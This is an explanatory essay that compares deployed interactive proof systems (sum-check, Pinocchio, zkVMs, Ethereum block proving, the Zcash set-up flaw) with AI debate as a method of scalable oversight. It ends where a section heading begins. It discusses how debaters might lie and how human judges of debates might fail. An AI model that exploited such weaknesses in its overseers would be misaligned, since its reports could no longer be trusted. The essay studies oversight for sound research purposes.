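# Lessons from deployed interactive proof systems for AI debate

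## Interactive proofs and AI debate: the shared idea

In an interactive proof, a weak party checks a claim made by a powerful party it does not trust, by asking questions and testing the answers. Computer scientists defined the idea in 1985 and spent the next decade working out which claims it could check. It then went unused in practice for years because the powerful party would have needed far too much computing time to produce its answers. Engineers have since reduced that time, and proof systems now protect money on public blockchains.

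AI debate is a 2018 proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of overseeing AI systems on tasks that people cannot check directly. Two AI models argue in front of a human judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge decides who won. The proposal draws an analogy with the theory of proofs. Deployed proof systems have a public record of the resources they required and how they failed. Debate has no comparable record, so the record of proof systems is the closest available substitute for field evidence on this way of checking.

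### Prover and verifier

The powerful party is the prover and the weak one is the verifier. Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) gives the example of a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and keeps only a small secret summary. The business sends the provider a program to run on the data, and the provider returns an answer. Rerunning the program to check the answer would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it, and the business no longer has the data. Instead, the business sends the provider a series of challenges and accepts or rejects the answer based on the responses.

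Such a system must be complete and sound. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and can use any strategy. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. The standard definition allows an error as large as 1/3 because repetition shrinks it. If the prover has to pass every one of k repetitions, an error of δ falls to δ<sup>k</sup>, so 81 repetitions reduce an error of 1/3 to below 2<sup>-128</sup>. Thaler gives 2<sup>-128</sup> as the sort of figure that designers of cryptographic systems aim for, because accepting even one false claim there can be catastrophic.

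It isn't obvious that a weak party could ever get such a guarantee. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) first defined interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, comparing them to proofs explained in a lecture, where listeners can interrupt, rather than proofs written in a book. In one of their examples, the prover claims that x is not a square modulo m, meaning that no whole number, multiplied by itself and divided by m, leaves the remainder x. Nobody knows an efficient way to check this without the prime factors of m. The verifier picks a random number, squares it, and secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the square, and on tails it sends the square multiplied by x. The prover must then say how the coin landed.

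If the claim is true, heads always produces a square and tails never does, so a prover with unlimited power can tell them apart every time. If the claim is false, both kinds of message are random squares and the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The verifier still cannot tell a square from a non-square, but it can catch the lie because it knows how its coin landed and the prover doesn't. Goldwasser and colleagues noted that the verifier has to trust only its coin.

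László Babai independently defined a similar system in the same year, as a game between Merlin, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power, and Arthur, a verifier with limited time and a source of randomness. In Babai's version, Merlin sees each coin toss as soon as Arthur makes it. Goldwasser and Sipser proved a year later that the two systems are equally powerful, even though the last example relied on a hidden coin. The verifier's coin tosses therefore don't have to be secret, but the prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next challenge.

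Interactive proofs need both randomness and interaction. Thaler explains that without randomness, the prover could predict every question, so it could send the whole conversation as one written text instead. Most researchers believe that with randomness but no interaction, the verifier can check little more than it could with an ordinary written proof.

### A sum-check by hand

The sum-check protocol, which grew out of work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in 1989, is the standard demonstration of how an interactive proof works on a real computation. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. With v variables, that sum has 2<sup>v</sup> terms, which quickly becomes too many for the verifier to add up. With the protocol, the verifier needs to evaluate the polynomial only once, at a random point.

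Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four terms are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 0, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 3, and their sum is 5. (Here the verifier could easily add them up itself. With a hundred variables it could not.) An honest run goes like this:

1. The prover claims the total 5. It also sends the sum with the first variable left open, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 2X + 3X = 5X. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claim: 0 + 5 = 5.
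2. The verifier draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 7, and sends it. Putting 7 into 5X gives 35, so the prover now has to show that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 35.
3. The prover sends g(7,Y) = 7Y + 14. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1 again: 14 + 21 = 35.
4. The verifier draws 4. The prover's last message gives 7·4 + 14 = 42. The verifier works out g(7,4) = 28 + 14 = 42 for itself, and accepts.

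Now suppose the prover claims 6. It cannot send 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, so it has to send another line whose values add up to 6, such as 6X. Two different lines agree in at most one point, and these two agree only at X = 0. Unless the verifier draws 0, which has a probability of 1/101, the prover has made another false claim. If the verifier draws 7, for example, the prover has claimed 42 when the true value is 35.

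In the second round, the prover needs a line whose values add up to 42, such as 14Y + 14. This agrees with the true line, 7Y + 14, only at Y = 0, so the prover has another 1/101 chance of escaping detection. If the verifier draws 4, the prover's line gives 70, the verifier's own calculation gives 42, and the verifier rejects the claim. Other choices of lines give the prover at best the same two chances, so it escapes with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

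In general, Thaler proves that with v variables, degree at most d in each, and a field of |F| numbers to draw from, the soundness error is at most vd/|F|. Practical systems use fields of at least 2<sup>128</sup> numbers. With a field that large, the prover in this example would escape detection with probability at most 2<sup>-127</sup>.

The prover must not know the draws in advance. If it knew that the first challenge would be 7, it could send 36X + 86. Modulo 101, the values of that line at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as the false claim requires, and its value at 7 is 35, the true value. The prover could then answer honestly from there, and the verifier would accept the false total of 6.

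Each false answer forces the prover to give another false answer about something smaller, until the prover makes a false claim about a number the verifier can compute. The verifier never learns where the sum went wrong. The protocol is still in use. *The Sum-check Protocol*, from a16z crypto, is part of the documentation for Jolt, a zkVM (a system that proves ordinary programs were executed correctly).

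### From conversation to a single message

Few people expected interactive proofs to be strong. Babai recounts in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) that it seemed plausible they could not even establish that a logical formula has no solution, and a theorem about machines with access to a shared oracle supported this view. On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed a few friends that the permanent had an interactive proof with several provers. The permanent is a number computed from a square table of numbers, like the determinant but without the minus signs, and computing it is infeasible even for tables of modest size. On 13 December, Nisan, Lund, Fortnow and Karloff announced a version that needed only one prover. A prover who gives a false value for a large table is forced to give false values for smaller and smaller tables, down to one with a single entry.

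Babai guesses that at least a dozen people then raced to find the limit of the method. Adi Shamir found it on 26 December, according to *Lecture Notes 22*. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir 1992) proves that the claims a verifier can check this way in polynomial time are exactly those that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial requirement grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The verifier is quick even though the computer may need exponentially many steps. Most researchers believe that this class of claims, PSPACE, is much larger than NP, the class of claims with short written proofs.

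Adding a second prover lets the verifier check still more, provided the two provers cannot communicate. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced these multi-prover proofs in 1988, and Thaler compares them to the police practice of questioning suspects in separate rooms. A single prover can tailor each answer to the questions it has already heard. With two provers, the verifier can ask the first all its questions and then repeat one, picked at random, to the second, which doesn't know what else was asked. The provers can be sure of passing only if they answer from a shared set of answers, with one fixed answer to each possible question.

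Babai, Fortnow and Lund show in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that two separated provers can convince a quick verifier of exactly those claims that have a written proof of up to exponential length. Their paper also treats the fixed script itself as a very long proof that the verifier samples in places.

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is written so that reading a few randomly chosen places reveals any error with high probability. The PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, showed that any conventional mathematical proof can be rewritten in this form. Walfish and Blumberg report in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that, with later refinements, the verifier need read only three randomly chosen bits. Reading so few bits leaves a considerable soundness error, the chance of accepting a proof of a false claim, but repeating the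 check reduces it.

A PCP is so long that receiving all of it would take the verifier more work than it saves. The verifier can't just ask the prover what the PCP says at certain places either, because a prover that knows the questions can make up a text to suit them. In Joe Kilian's 1992 solution, the prover first writes out the PCP and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to the whole text. The verifier names the places it wants to see only after receiving the fingerprint, and the prover opens only those places.

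Cryptography adds the assumption that the prover has limited computing power, since a prover with enough of it could break the fingerprint and change the text afterwards. Systems that are sound only under this assumption are called arguments, to distinguish them from proofs in the strict sense.

In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the conversation between prover and verifier. The prover feeds the fingerprint of its proof into a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled number that nobody can control. It uses the output to choose the places that the verifier would have chosen at random. This substitution is called the Fiat–Shamir transform, after the two cryptographers who introduced it in 1986. The prover then sends one short message that anyone can check at any time.

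The modern version of such a message is the SNARK, a short proof, sent in one piece, that is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Many SNARKs are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. To prove anything about a program, its developers must first translate it into a circuit, a list of algebraic constraints that the values in a correct run must satisfy. The guarantee covers only the circuit, so it may not hold for the program if the translation contains an error. Some SNARKs also need a trusted set-up, a one-time generation of public parameters. The people who run it must destroy the secret randomness they used, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs.

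### Debate as Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it

Walfish and Blumberg reprint the opening of a 1991 paper, where Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers' software is powerful and unreliable. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes roughly the same situation, with a person in place of the PC and AI models in place of the supercomputers.

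"AI safety via debate" starts from the way people train AI systems to behave as intended. On easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do. On harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can still recognise a good result. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. People could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be flawed too, and so may the replies to them. Continuing this exchange of criticisms and replies leads to a debate.

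In AI debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, with instructions to reward, roughly, whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters choose their own answers and may even give the same one, although Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar in their own experiment.

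The model is trained by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. It debates a copy of itself, and the verdicts serve as the reward. Because human time is expensive, a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, was expected to judge most of the debates. After training, users would normally take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

All this depends on the authors' central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They present this as an empirical matter. If it holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

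"AI safety via debate" first illustrates debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds better to the judge. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. A full justification would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch. A debater loses by abandoning a line of argument, for example by switching to Hawaii.

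The second illustration, counting prime numbers, is closer to sum-check. For example, there are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven, with four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob disputes the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again disputes the second count. She splits that range into one prime at 12 or 13 and one at 14 or 15. Bob disputes the last pair, and Alice, who now has to name a prime in it, says 15.

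The judge now only has to decide whether 15 is prime, which is called the leaf question. Each exchange halves the range, so a debate about a billion numbers would need about thirty exchanges. The debaters, however, must know the correct counts for the large ranges. In general, the honest debater may have to carry out an exponentially long computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later tried to reduce this computation in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

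The 2018 paper reports results from one experiment, and they support the rule that debaters state their answers first. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, three each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the dishonest one had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% when it could adapt its answer during the game. The experiment did not test the central claim about human judges, since no person was judging and neither debater could misreport a pixel.

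The roles in debate correspond fairly directly to those in an interactive proof. The judge is the verifier, and both debaters take the prover's role, since the judge trusts neither. The leaf question corresponds to the evaluation g(7,4) at the end of the sum-check. Completeness becomes the requirement that an honest debater with a true answer wins, and soundness the requirement that a dishonest one loses. Bob's choice of which half to dispute replaces the random challenge. In theory it works equally well, because debate with perfect play and an efficient judge also reaches PSPACE. But Bob has to find the lie and want to expose it, while a random challenge can be chosen without knowing where the lie is. Debate also differs from a multi-prover proof, where the provers argue for the same claim and must not hear each other, because debaters are rivals who hear everything.

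The largest change from a proof system to a debate is in the final step. In a proof system, this step is an exact check, such as whether g(7,4) equals 42. In a debate, it is a human's judgment. Irving and colleagues described several ways this judgment might fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They may lose track of a long debate even if they could follow each step alone, and some sound arguments will depend on concepts they have never encountered. Irving and colleagues took their complexity argument to suggest that there is some threshold of judging ability above which the only practical limit is the strength of the debaters. They left it to experiments to determine whether people are above that threshold.

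## From Pepper to Ethereum block proofs: what proving has cost

By the early 1990s a weak verifier could, in theory, check enormous computations, but proving them took too much computation to be practical. The first interactive proofs required the prover to run for exponential time. Walfish and Blumberg estimate that proofs built directly from the PCP theorem would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, and would have needed more bits of storage than the universe has atoms.

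In 2011, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish described their early designs for proving that a computer had multiplied two m × m matrices correctly, in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*. In the worst design, the prover had to perform more than 10<sup>16</sup> × m<sup>9</sup> operations. For m = 128, that is about 10<sup>35</sup> operations, which would take a processor doing a billion a second about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> years. Multiplying the same matrices without a proof takes a few milliseconds.

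### Pepper, Ginger and Zaatar

Theorists had spent years shortening PCPs, and the short ones are so intricate that Setty and colleagues doubted anyone could program one without bugs. In 2007 Yuval Ishai, Eyal Kushilevitz and Rafail Ostrovsky went back to the simplest kind of PCP, an exponentially long table in which every entry is a weighted sum of the same fixed list of numbers. If the list is 3 and 5, for example, the entry for the weights 2 and 1 is 2·3 + 1·5 = 11.

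The prover therefore doesn't have to write out the table. It keeps the list and computes the entries the verifier asks for. To keep the prover from switching lists between questions, the verifier first has it compute a weighted sum of the list using encrypted weights. The prover's later answers must be consistent with that sum.

Setty and colleagues made four changes to this scheme:

- They replaced circuits of true-or-false values with arithmetic constraints on large numbers. For matrix multiplication this cut the number of values in the circuit by a factor of 10,000. The prover's work grew with the square of that number, so it fell by a factor of 100 million.
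- They split the multiplication into its many small, independent sums and encoded each one separately, which saved roughly another factor of 100.
- They disguised the verifier's questions with a special-purpose method instead of general and very slow encryption.
- They reused the disguised questions from one run to the next, so that the verifier paid for its set-up only once.

At the time, the team had security proofs for only the first two changes. A single pass of the check could miss a wrong answer with probability almost 7/8, so they ran it 80 times in parallel, which cut the chance of a miss to below 3 in 100,000. For matrices with more than about 600 rows, checking the product took less work than computing it. The prover did about 12m times the work of plain multiplication, where m is the number of rows, or 7,200 times at 600 rows. The paper still calls this practical, partly because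 the team no longer worried about being ridiculed.

Pepper, the full system, followed in 2012. Programmers had to write its constraints by hand. Ginger, from the same group, added a compiler that produced them from a program, and it could handle comparisons such as "a is less than b", which Pepper could not express efficiently. Both systems still required the prover's list to contain the product of every pair of values in the computation, so a computation with a million values needed a list of a trillion products. The verifier's questions were as long as the list.

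Zaatar (2013) removed this problem with an encoding by Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova. The encoding turns the circuit into polynomials, one of which divides another if and only if all the constraints hold. The verifier can test the division at a random point, as in sum-check. The list now grows nearly in proportion to the size of the computation instead of with its square. The encoding also works for any computation without side effects, whereas Pepper and Ginger needed repetitive programs and a special encoding for each.

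### Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol, and Pinocchio

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum instead designed a protocol that kept the interaction between prover and verifier. It starts from the circuit's output and uses sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the input, which the verifier already has. The prover needs only polynomial time, which is why the paper's subtitle is "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", meaning people without magical powers.

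In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built a version called CMT, which used an algebraic shortcut to reduce the prover's work by several orders of magnitude. Thaler then brought the prover's work on some computations down to between 10 and 100 times that of plain execution. Neither version uses cryptography or needs a set-up. However, the circuit must consist of similar blocks side by side, and CMT cannot test which of two numbers is larger. A later system, Allspice, handled more kinds of program but needed a modest set-up.

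Pinocchio (Parno et al., 2013) uses the same polynomial encoding as Zaatar but encrypts the verifier's questions, so the prover answers them without learning which places in the proof they concern. Because the questions stay secret, the verifier can reuse them. One set-up therefore covers every future run of the same program, whereas Zaatar needs a new one for each batch of runs.

Pinocchio is a SNARK, and the encrypted questions are its trusted set-up. Making the proof zero-knowledge adds almost no overhead, but Pinocchio's prover and set-up require somewhat more computation than Zaatar's.

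### When checking beat recomputing

Walfish and Blumberg's group rebuilt these systems and tested them on the same hardware by multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices. Multiplying the matrices locally with exact arithmetic took 103 milliseconds. The last column of the table gives the number of runs after which set-up and checking had taken the verifier less total time than recomputing would have.

| System | Checking one result | Set-up | Runs to break even |
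|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 36 ms | none | 1 |
| Thaler's version | 12 ms | none | 1 |
| Zaatar | 26 ms | minutes | thousands |
| Pinocchio | 10 ms | minutes | thousands |
| Ginger | 14 ms | about a day | 980,000 |
| TinyRAM | 10 ms | about nine months | 265 million |

TinyRAM accepts ordinary C programs, and its numbers are extrapolations because it could not run a computation of this size. The more general systems take longer to set up. In a longer version of the survey, Walfish and Blumberg put the increase at roughly 100 times from Allspice to the group that includes Zaatar and Pinocchio, and another 100 times from that group to TinyRAM.

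The choice of baseline favors all six systems. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, the same multiplication takes 3.5 milliseconds, and none of the systems can check a result that fast at this size. Checking would be faster than multiplying for large enough matrices, because the work of checking grows as m² and the work of multiplying grows as m³.

These figures also cover only the verifier's work. Outside the special cases that suited Thaler's version, proving took several orders of magnitude more computation than just running the program, and Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys".

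### Programs as circuits

Much of the overhead came from translating the program into a circuit. A circuit can't skip a step or go back to an earlier one, so a loop that might run a thousand times has to be written out a thousand times. If a program chooses among four options, the circuit has to include all four, and the prover has to do the work for each. In most of the early systems, the programmer had to fix the maximum number of iterations of every loop in advance.

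Memory access took even more work to prove, because real programs constantly look up data at addresses they compute as they run, and the early circuits had no efficient way to express this. Pantry, a 2013 extension of Zaatar and Pinocchio, protected stored data with a cryptographic hash, which made each memory access take tens of thousands of times as much work to prove as a basic arithmetic operation.

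For TinyRAM, Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues wrote a circuit for a simple processor, repeated it once for every step the processor takes, and supplied the program as data. This let them run any C program without translating it into its own circuit, and in a later version all programs with the same number of steps could share one set-up. But because the circuits included the whole processor at every step, they were orders of magnitude larger than Pinocchio's or Zaatar's for the same program. Buffet (2015) combined TinyRAM's treatment of memory with circuits tailored to each program. It accepted nearly all of C, and proving took about two orders of magnitude less computation than with TinyRAM.

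In *A wishlist for verifiable computation*, a talk given after Buffet appeared, Walfish said bluntly that these systems were still far from usable. The field had by then reduced overhead by 20 orders of magnitude relative to a naive implementation, but even Buffet's overhead was still terrible compared with plain execution. Part of that comparison was extrapolated because not all the systems could run the test programs at full size. Memory ran out at around 10 million gates, and set-up took 10 to 30 minutes.

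Walfish put a thousandfold improvement for both the prover and the set-up at the top of the wishlist. Walfish also asked for an efficient way to prove programs that use files and devices, for security based on more standard assumptions, and for protocols that avoid circuits. In return, Walfish was willing to give up a lot, including short proofs and some of the verifier's speed. When asked how much of the overhead came from cryptography, Walfish guessed that removing it would save a factor of about 100, which would still have left a large overhead.

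Engineers eventually returned to TinyRAM's idea of building a circuit for a processor. Systems built this way are called zkVMs, and developers who use them never see the constraints. Memory no longer accounts for most of the proving work. According to *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025), reading memory in the zkVM RISC Zero takes one processor cycle if the data is already loaded, although loading a new page takes about 1,130 cycles. RISC Zero and its competitor SP1 still have no built-in floating-point arithmetic and run one instruction at a time. On a standard set of scientific programs, both were orders of magnitude slower than normal execution.

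Developers speed up zkVM proving with precompiles, which are special circuits for common operations such as hashing and checking signatures. Precompiles bring back the hand-written constraints that zkVMs were supposed to make unnecessary, and the risk that a developer leaves one out.

### Proving an Ethereum block

Ethereum is a public ledger that also runs programs, and it is maintained by computers called validators. Every 12 seconds, one validator proposes a block of transactions, and the others rerun them all to check the result. The network can therefore process no more than an ordinary validator can keep up with. With a proof, one machine would do the heavy computation and the rest would only download and check the proof, as Neuder (2026) describes in *A native zkEVM scales bandwidth, not just execution*.

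For this to work, the proof has to be ready before the next block arrives. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1* (Gold, 2025) gives the Ethereum Foundation's definition of real-time proving. Blocks come every 12 seconds and data needs about 1.5 seconds to cross the network, so a prover should finish 99% of blocks within 10 seconds. Its hardware should cost at most $100,000 and draw at most 10 kilowatts, about what a house can supply. The Foundation wants people to be able to prove blocks at home as a safeguard in case a few large operators refuse to process certain transactions.

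The hardware needed for this has shrunk quickly. In May 2025 the startup Succinct proved 93% of a sample of 10,000 blocks in under 12 seconds each, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. It used 200 Nvidia RTX 4090s, which are high-end consumer graphics cards. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum hitting real-time zk-proof milestone is ‘ZK man on the moon moment’* put the power draw near 100 kilowatts. It also reported a caution from Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, that the result was for average blocks, while a network that depends on proofs must also handle the blocks that are slowest to prove.

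Later that year, Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reported proving 99.7% of blocks in under 12 seconds on 16 of the newer RTX 5090 cards. By July 2026, four of those cards were enough. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reported that a preview of the zkVM OpenVM proved 7,200 blocks in an average of 5.0 seconds each, and 99% of them within 9.7 seconds.

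In October 2026 the company ZKsync reported doing the same with a single card (EconoTimes, *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*, 2026). A year earlier, Sun reported an average time of 2.5 minutes on one RTX 4090 in *OpenVM is live on EthProofs* (2025).

Ethereum does not yet rely on any of these proofs. The Foundation has been running a trial on Sepolia, a test version of the network, with 16 cards split between two programs for executing blocks. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) reports more than 36,000 proofs by late October. The engineer in charge still advised validators to keep executing every block themselves.

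The main network also has to leave provers enough time. The *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* says they have only one to two seconds under the current way of producing blocks, and will have six to nine after the Glamsterdam upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation plans to make proofs optional for validators at first, so that a failure would not stop the network. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) says the larger redesign around proofs will follow another upgrade, planned for 2027.

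### What became cheaper

The price of a proof has fallen even faster than the hardware requirement, although published figures disagree on how fast. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, reported that over nine months the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. The annual review from Ethproofs (2025), the Foundation's public scoreboard for provers, reported a 15-fold fall in cost in one part and a fall from $1.69 to under a cent in another. The scoreboard had been estimating costs from the list price of the cloud machine that each team said was closest to its own.

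Its replacement is simpler. Ethproofs (2025) now multiplies the number of cards by the proving time and by the median rental price of an RTX 5090, typically $0.37 to $0.47 an hour. Four cards working for 5.0 seconds then cost between 0.20 and 0.26 cents. Ethereum produces about 2.6 million blocks a year, so proving all of them would cost roughly $5,400 to $6,900. At $1.69 each, it would have cost $4.4 million. (Cards that have to be ready for every block also cost money while they wait. Renting four around the clock comes to between $13,000 and $16,500 a year.)

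The verifier also has little work to do. According to Ethproofs, a modified version of one Ethereum program checked several proofs per block in milliseconds. The verifier no longer needs months of set-up, since one processor circuit serves every program. The Foundation's definition also rules out trusted set-ups.

The prover still does far more work than a computer that simply runs the block. LambdaClass, a software firm, measured its Ethereum program at 0.33 billion gas per second, where gas is Ethereum's unit of computation. At that speed, a full block at the mid-2026 limit of 60 million gas would take about 0.18 seconds to run. OpenVM's average proving time of 5.0 seconds is about 27 times as long, and OpenVM needs four graphics cards that each carry out thousands of calculations at once.

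The gap is much wider when measured on the same kind of processor, without graphics cards or precompiles. In a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, published shortly before the first real-time proofs, Thaler put it at a factor of close to a million and said it had hardly changed in a year. Thaler expected a few zkVMs to get below 100,000 by the end of 2025 and thought mainstream use would probably require 10,000 or less.

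Thaler notes that graphics cards and precompiles can easily make a zkVM 50 times faster on Ethereum blocks, because so much of the work in a block is hashing and checking signatures. Programs that do little of either gain less. So the price of block proofs has fallen more than the cost of proving computations in general.

The OpenVM figures are for 100 bits of security, meaning an attacker would need about 2<sup>100</sup> steps to forge a proof. The Foundation wants 128 bits by the end of 2026, and Kadianakis warns that more security usually means larger proofs, which take longer to send across the network.

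### Who paid for it

The first major use was private money. Zerocash, a 2014 design for a digital currency that later became Zcash, uses proofs to show that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much. The people checking a payment can't recompute the result themselves because they must not see the data. The slowdown from proving was also easier to tolerate because each payment needs only a small, fixed computation. Walfish named Zerocash in the talk as a use where the prover's extra computation might be tolerable.

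Rollups came next. A rollup runs transactions outside Ethereum and posts the results there, and some rollups attach a proof that the results are right. Rollups already paid Ethereum to store their data. In an early, undated comparison, Succinct put that fee at $0.10 to $0.25 per transaction and the proof at about $0.02. Succinct sells proving services and had an interest in the comparison, but it does show why proving a transaction could be many thousand times slower than running it and still add little to the total cost, because the transaction took very little computation and the storage fee was large by comparison.

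Ethereum's own blocks are an extreme case of this. Thaler estimated that a machine following the network does only about $25 worth of computing a year. Even if a year of proofs costs $6,000, that is what about 240 such machines spend on computing, and Ethereum has thousands. In the early systems, one verifier had to repeat a computation thousands of times before the proof was worthwhile, but on a blockchain it can be worthwhile on the first run because thousands of verifiers check the same result.

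When a cloud provider runs a computation, usually only the customer wants the result checked. Walfish and Blumberg's survey was aimed mainly at cloud computing, and they considered large data-processing jobs the most promising application. They mentioned anonymous versions of Bitcoin only as a speculative idea. They guessed that the overhead, still a few orders of magnitude too high for use in the cloud, might fall enough within a few years. It didn't, and in a16z crypto's article Thaler still called it "plainly too high" for applications beyond blockchains.

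Cloud customers can also check results more cheaply by running the job with two providers and comparing the answers, which doubles the bill, or by recomputing a random sample of the work. Walfish and Blumberg point out that two providers may share the same faulty software and that a sample will probably miss a rare error. Proofs avoid both problems, but only a customer who was very worried about those errors would pay thousands of times the price of the job.

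## Broken set-up: Zcash in 2018, Veil Cash and FoomCash in 2026

Zcash, a private currency based on the Zerocash design, launched in October 2016. Its network accepts a hidden payment only if it comes with a valid SNARK, and the first version used a variant of Pinocchio. Anyone who could forge such a proof could create coins from nothing, and the currency's privacy would hide the counterfeits. For most of the next two years, an expert with a copy of one public file could have forged these proofs.

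### What a trusted set-up produces

A prover that knows its challenges in advance can cheat, as the sum-check example showed. Pinocchio's set-up therefore encrypts the random point at which the verifier tests the prover's polynomials. The encryption still allows some arithmetic, so a prover can combine the encrypted values to evaluate its polynomials at the secret point without learning the point.

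The set-up also draws secret multipliers and publishes many of the encrypted values in pairs, where the second value is the first times a multiplier. The verifier checks that matching parts of a proof have the same ratio. A prover that doesn't know the multiplier can pass this check only by combining published pairs, so what it can build depends on which values the set-up publishes in pairs.

In an ordinary interactive proof, a leaked challenge ruins one conversation. Leaked set-up secrets remain dangerous for as long as anyone uses the parameters.

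Zcash divided its secrets among six people, using a method that Bowe, Gabizon and Green (2017) describe in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*. Forging a proof would have taken all six shares, so one participant destroying their share was enough to protect the currency. Payments would have stayed private even if all six were dishonest.

According to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), the participants removed the wireless and network chips from brand-new computers, wrote their public results to DVDs and destroyed the machines afterwards. One of them used the name John Dobbertin. Edward Snowden first said in 2022 that he was Dobbertin (Locke, *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man*). The protocol was designed so that his identity would not matter, since only one of the six participants had to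 be honest.

The company also published a transcript of the ceremony so that outsiders could check it.

### The surplus parameters

The ceremony followed a 2014 paper by Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza, who had adapted Pinocchio. They added public parameters that neither the prover nor the verifier used. Some programmers left these out, which made their versions immune, according to *The infinite inflation glitch*, a later technical account.

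Every proof concerns a public claim. The verifier computes the claim's share of the check, and the prover supplies the rest. Pinocchio publishes no pairs for the values that represent the claim, so a prover cannot mix those values into its own share. The surplus parameters supplied those pairs, so a prover could change the claim, adjust its own share to compensate, and still pass the check.

*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) shows that anyone with one valid proof could turn it into a proof of any other claim. The verifier would have accepted the forgery every time, so the soundness error was 1.

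Pinocchio had a security proof. According to *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure in Cryptocurrencies*, a review of such cases, Ben-Sasson and colleagues left one out of their 2014 paper because their scheme was so similar to Pinocchio. An unproven lemma had already led to a different flaw in their variant, which Bryan Parno, one of Pinocchio's designers, reported in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM’s SNARK* (Parno, 2015). To save the verifier some work, the team had moved part of the check to the prover, and the lemma they used to justify the change was false.

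That protocol appeared only in a technical report, but many later papers cited the peer-reviewed version, which didn't contain it. Parno confirmed on small examples that libsnark, the team's software, accepted wrong results. Zerocash and Buffet built on the unsound protocol, so their papers understated how much work proving takes. The libsnark team began to repair the protocol, but the surplus parameters remained in the published description.

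A professional audit before Zcash's launch had little chance of finding the flaw, because it was in the design that the programmers had followed. The security firm NCC Group compared the code with the specification and found 15 issues, none of them critical, but it did not rigorously review the underlying cryptography (*Zcash Cryptography and Code Review*, 2016).

Gabizon worked for the company behind Zcash and had helped write the 2017 paper on the ceremony. He noticed the mistake on 1 March 2018 while finishing a presentation for the next day, as Hackett (2019) recounts in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. Gabizon's 2019 paper also proves the variant secure once the surplus values are removed. The proof requires the circuit's polynomials to meet an algebraic condition and covers only attackers who use the encryption as a black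 box.

### A quiet repair

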